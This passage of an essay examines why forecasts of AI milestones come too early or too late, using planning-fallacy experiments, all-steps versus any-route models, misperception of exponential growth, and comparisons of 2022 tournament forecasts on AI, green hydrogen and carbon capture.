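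Roy and colleagues then directly compared time estimates from people doing a task and people watching it, using 106 pairs of students. A coin toss assigned the roles in each pair. The task was either to count 250 sheets of paper or to find the spelling mistakes in a one-page story. Among the pairs who made their estimates beforehand, the median prediction for counting was 5 minutes from the students doing it and 4 from the observers, but it took 7. For spelling, the predictions were 5.5 and 6 minutes, and it took 4. Both groups underestimated the time for counting and overestimated it for spelling, with no significant difference in bias between them.

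This is good evidence that watching someone else do a task isn't enough to remove the planning fallacy, let alone reverse it. But these tasks lasted only minutes, and the students did them without interruption. A thesis can be late because its author spends three weeks on something else, which couldn't happen in this experiment. AI forecasts are also about dates, which makes them closer to the predictions Buehler and colleagues studied.

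Recent AI forecasts fit the earlier experiment. In Todd's comparison, company leaders predicted dates that were a little too early, while superforecasters, AI experts and the public expected too little progress. However, these groups differ in more than their role. Besides having products to sell, leaders see models before the public does and choose what to predict, while members of a forecasting panel answer questions someone else wrote.

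A forecaster's role also can't explain why the same group's forecasts miss in both directions. The researchers surveyed in 2016 were outside observers of most of the milestones on their list, but of the 14 with clear forecast errors, seven came early and seven came late. Nor does working on a problem always make people expect success too soon. Rémi Coulom was developing one of the strongest Go programs when he forecast that a program would beat a top professional eight years later than one did. But his forecast was about any program, not specifically his own.

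### Every step or any route

A project is finished only when every step is done, while a capability arrives as soon as one route to it succeeds. Projects can therefore finish later than forecast and capabilities can arrive earlier, even if nobody is biased about any single step or route.

Suppose a project has five steps that have to happen one after another, and each has a median length of two years. A planner who adds up the medians will expect the project to take ten years. But a two-year step can't finish more than two years ahead of schedule, and it can easily run five or ten years over. Statisticians often describe lengths like these with a lognormal distribution, in which the logarithm of the length follows a bell curve. If the standard deviation of that logarithm, σ, is 1, the average length of a step is

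2 × *e*^(σ²/2) = 2 × 1.65 = 3.3 years

The five steps therefore take 16.5 years on average, against a plan of ten. The median for the whole project is about 14 years, and the chance of finishing within ten is about one in four. The planner was right that each step was equally likely to take more or less than two years, and the only mistake was adding the medians together. The overrun is smaller for more predictable work, with an average total of 11.3 years if σ is 0.5.

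Now suppose three teams are trying to reach the same capability by different routes. Each route takes 15 years on average, and a team that hasn't succeeded yet has the same chance of succeeding in the next year however long it has been trying. This is an exponential distribution, and its median is 15 × ln 2, or 10.4 years. If the routes are independent, the chance that at least one team is about to succeed is three times as high at any moment, so the median time to the first success is

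(15 × ln 2) ÷ 3 = 3.5 years

A forecaster who judges one route perfectly but ignores the other two will give a date about seven years too late.

The advantage shrinks when the routes depend on each other. Suppose each route still takes 15 years on average, but all three teams must first wait for cheaper computers. If the wait averages ten years and the remaining work averages five, and both follow exponential distributions, the median is 12.3 years for a single route and 8.7 years for the first success. A forecaster who ignores the other routes is then only about three and a half years too late. If the teams share every obstacle, they all succeed at the same time and the advantage disappears.

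Real routes also have their own steps, so combining the two models is more realistic. Suppose each team works independently on its own five-step project, with σ = 1 and a ten-year plan, and an outside forecaster believes the plan.

| Number of teams | Median time to first success | Signed error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | About 14 years | About +4 years |
| 3 | Between 9 and 10 years | Slightly below zero |
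| 10 | About 7 years | About −3 years |

In every row, the teams take an average of 6.5 years longer than they planned. But with ten teams, the capability still usually arrives before the forecast date, because the fastest team determines when it arrives. Projects in a field can therefore tend to run late during the same years that capabilities arrive early.

Computer Go is a reasonable example of the any-route model. Feng-hsiung Hsu and David Levy each had a particular route in mind, and DeepMind succeeded with a different one. A forecaster can't list every route that might work, and leaving any out makes the forecast date later.

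Driverless cars are harder to fit to this model. Google, Tesla and the company that Ford funded used different technology, but all missed their dates. They may have shared the hardest part of the problem, which is coping safely with rare events on the road. If so, their attempts were not fully independent.

### Growing inputs

Forecasters may also expect too little progress because they underestimate how fast a field's resources are growing. Suppose AI researchers have 1 unit of computing power, this amount doubles every year, and a milestone needs 16 units. The milestone will arrive after four doublings, or four years. Researchers gained 0.5 units over the past year, so a forecaster who assumes they will gain the same amount every year will expect the other 15 units to take 15 ÷ 0.5 = 30 years. The signed error is 4 − 30 = −26 years.

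Few AI specialists would assume that computing power grows in a straight line, but psychologists have found that most people have poor intuitions about exponential growth. In experiments from the 1970s, people saw the first few values of an exponential series and estimated later ones. According to *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, their answers typically fitted a curve with less than a fifth of the true exponent. To someone who perceives a fifth of the exponent, a quantity that doubles every year seems to double every five years, so the milestone in the example would seem to be 20 years away. Giving people more values didn't improve their answers.

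*Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth* reports that people did much better with exponential series that were falling than with ones that were rising. Forecasters might therefore find it easier to judge how fast the cost of a given ability is falling than how fast ability is rising, though the experiments used abstract numbers and graphs.

In a more recent experiment, Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022) asked 521 people to extend trends in scatterplots. They extended straight lines precisely and largely without bias, but consistently underestimated exponential growth when the data were noisy, whether they gave a number or pointed to a place on the graph. Cordes, Foltice and Langer point out in *Misperception of Exponential Growth* that a calculator can correct people's arithmetic but not a misunderstanding of how such growth works.

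It is unclear how much of this applies to professional AI forecasters. Ajeya Cotra, for example, knew the trend in software tasks and allowed for a recent speed-up, but she misjudged the future growth rate. Predicting that rate is harder than working out what a given rate implies.

Forecasters may also understand exponential growth but doubt that it will continue. Participants in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament doubted that spending on training runs would keep growing exponentially. Their doubt was reasonable, since no company can multiply its spending forever, but the growth continued over the next few years.

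The tournament also provides some evidence that forecasters should give more weight to trends. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, a simple algorithm that extended the current trend did better than individual participants. Even the median forecasts, which were considerably more accurate than a typical individual's, didn't clearly beat it. But this result covers all 38 graded questions, many of them about things that change slowly, so it doesn't show that the algorithm would have predicted AI's progress.

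### Hydrogen, carbon capture and the finish line

Many capability milestones require only one public success. AlphaGo had to win one match against Lee Sedol, but it didn't have to win every later match, run on a cheap computer or meet safety regulations. A commercial product has to be reliable, lawful and affordable, which can take much longer.

If a system succeeds on 10% of its attempts, its chance of at least one success in 20 independent attempts is 1 − 0.9^20, or 88%, so it will probably produce an impressive demonstration. Even a system that succeeds 90% of the time has only a 0.9^20, or 12%, chance of succeeding on all 20 attempts. Reliability can also take a long time to improve. If the failure rate halves every year, raising the success rate from 50% to 99.9% takes nine years, so someone who sees the early demonstration and expects a product in two or three years will be disappointed.

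The 2022 tournament allows a comparison of capability and project forecasts made by the same people. Its participants were 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, according to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*. They underestimated AI's test scores but overestimated two climate technologies: green hydrogen, which companies make with renewable electricity, and direct air capture, which removes carbon dioxide from the atmosphere.

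| Outcome in 2024 | Superforecasters' median | Experts' median | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of green hydrogen, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, tonnes per year | 320,000 | 600,000 | 10,000 |

Hydrogen cost two thirds more than the superforecasters expected and more than twice what the experts expected. The amount of carbon dioxide captured was 1/32 of the superforecasters' median forecast and 1/60 of the experts'.

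The superforecasters' results are hard to explain by role, because they were mostly outside observers of both AI and climate technology. Difficulty imagining exponential growth doesn't explain the results well either, because people who expected 32 times as much carbon capture as there turned out to be could clearly imagine rapid growth.

The difference in what the questions measured is a better explanation. The hydrogen question was about cost and the carbon capture question was about the total amount removed, so a successful prototype would have made almost no difference to either. The AI questions were about the best result any system had achieved. A company could satisfy them with a model that was expensive to run, unreliable at other work and not yet on sale.

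But the comparison has only two climate outcomes and four closely related AI outcomes. The experts who answered the climate questions were probably not the same people as the AI experts, so we can compare the same group's forecasts on both topics only for the superforecasters. We also can't express the climate errors in years, because neither technology had reached the forecast level by 2024 and we don't know when they will.

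AI and climate technology also differ in ways unrelated to what counts as completion. Hydrogen and carbon capture companies have to build large industrial plants, and their costs depend on electricity prices and interest rates, while AI companies were multiplying their spending on computers. Faster growth in inputs could explain the contrast between the two fields as well as the difference in what counts as completion does.

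Comparing different AI outcomes helps to separate these explanations. If demanding criteria were enough to make outcomes late, AI companies' revenue should have been late too, because it depends on people paying for a product. But by July, OpenAI and Anthropic had reached the revenue that the superforecasters expected for the end of 2026. Effects on the whole economy require even more, because businesses have to reorganise their work. Most forecasters expected those effects to be small by now, and Todd reports that they were right. So people can allow for slow adoption when they consider it, but they sometimes expect it to be slower than it is.

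### The late forecasts of the 1960s

Some of these explanations for recent early arrivals don't fit the AI forecasts of the late 1950s and 1960s, which were mostly too early. The clearest example is misjudged exponential growth. Computers were improving rapidly then too, so forecasters who underestimated this should have predicted dates that were too late. But Herbert Simon's date for a computer chess champion was thirty years too early.

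Employers need machines that work reliably and cost less than people, so a single successful demonstration doesn't fulfill a prediction that machines would do any job a person can. This helps explain errors in such predictions, but not the error in Simon's chess forecast, which one match was enough to settle.

The forecaster's role may partly explain the difference. Simon was helping to write a chess program around the time he made his prediction, so he may have been thinking like a planner, but he didn't say that his own program would win. I. J. Good's guess about machines taking over scientific problems was even less like a schedule for his own work.

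The all-steps model fits these forecasts better, especially if the forecasters didn't know about some of the steps. Adding the medians of known steps makes a plan too short, and leaving steps out makes it shorter still. We can express a similar mistake in terms of computing power. If a milestone needs *R* times as much computing power as researchers have now, and computing power doubles every *D* years, the wait is

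*D* × log₂ *R*

With *D* = 2, someone who thinks *R* is 32 will expect to wait ten years. If *R* is really about a million, the wait is 40 years and the signed error is +30. These numbers are invented to match Simon's forecast, but Alan Turing's forecast can be roughly checked because he specified how much storage a machine would need. Llama 3.1 405B, one of the models that later met his prediction about fooling interrogators, needs about 6,500 times that amount. That is between 12 and 13 doublings, or about 25 years at two years each, and GPT-4.5 met the prediction about 25 years late. The close match is partly luck, since two years is only a round figure and a smaller model might have been good enough.

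The formula also shows how forecasters can err in the other direction. They will expect too long a wait if they overestimate *D*, as the tournament's participants did when they expected spending on training to level off. They will make the same error if they overestimate *R*, as Douglas Hofstadter may have done when he assumed that a machine would need something like the architecture of the human mind.

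The any-route model can explain the late outcomes only if there were few independent routes in the 1960s, which may have been the case. The organisers of the 1956 Dartmouth project planned to bring together ten people. A field that small is closer to the one-team row of the table, where outcomes come late. Today's field, with many companies and thousands of researchers, may be closer to the ten-team row, where outcomes come early. Angry Birds also fits this idea, because it is a late milestone that few groups have attempted.

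The number of teams can't explain everything. In the example, going from one team to ten moves the signed error by only about seven years, and Simon's forecast was off by thirty. Nobody has measured how many independent routes the field had in either period. There may be fewer independent routes today than there appear to be, because the leading companies all train large neural networks in similar ways. An obstacle to that method could delay all of them at once.
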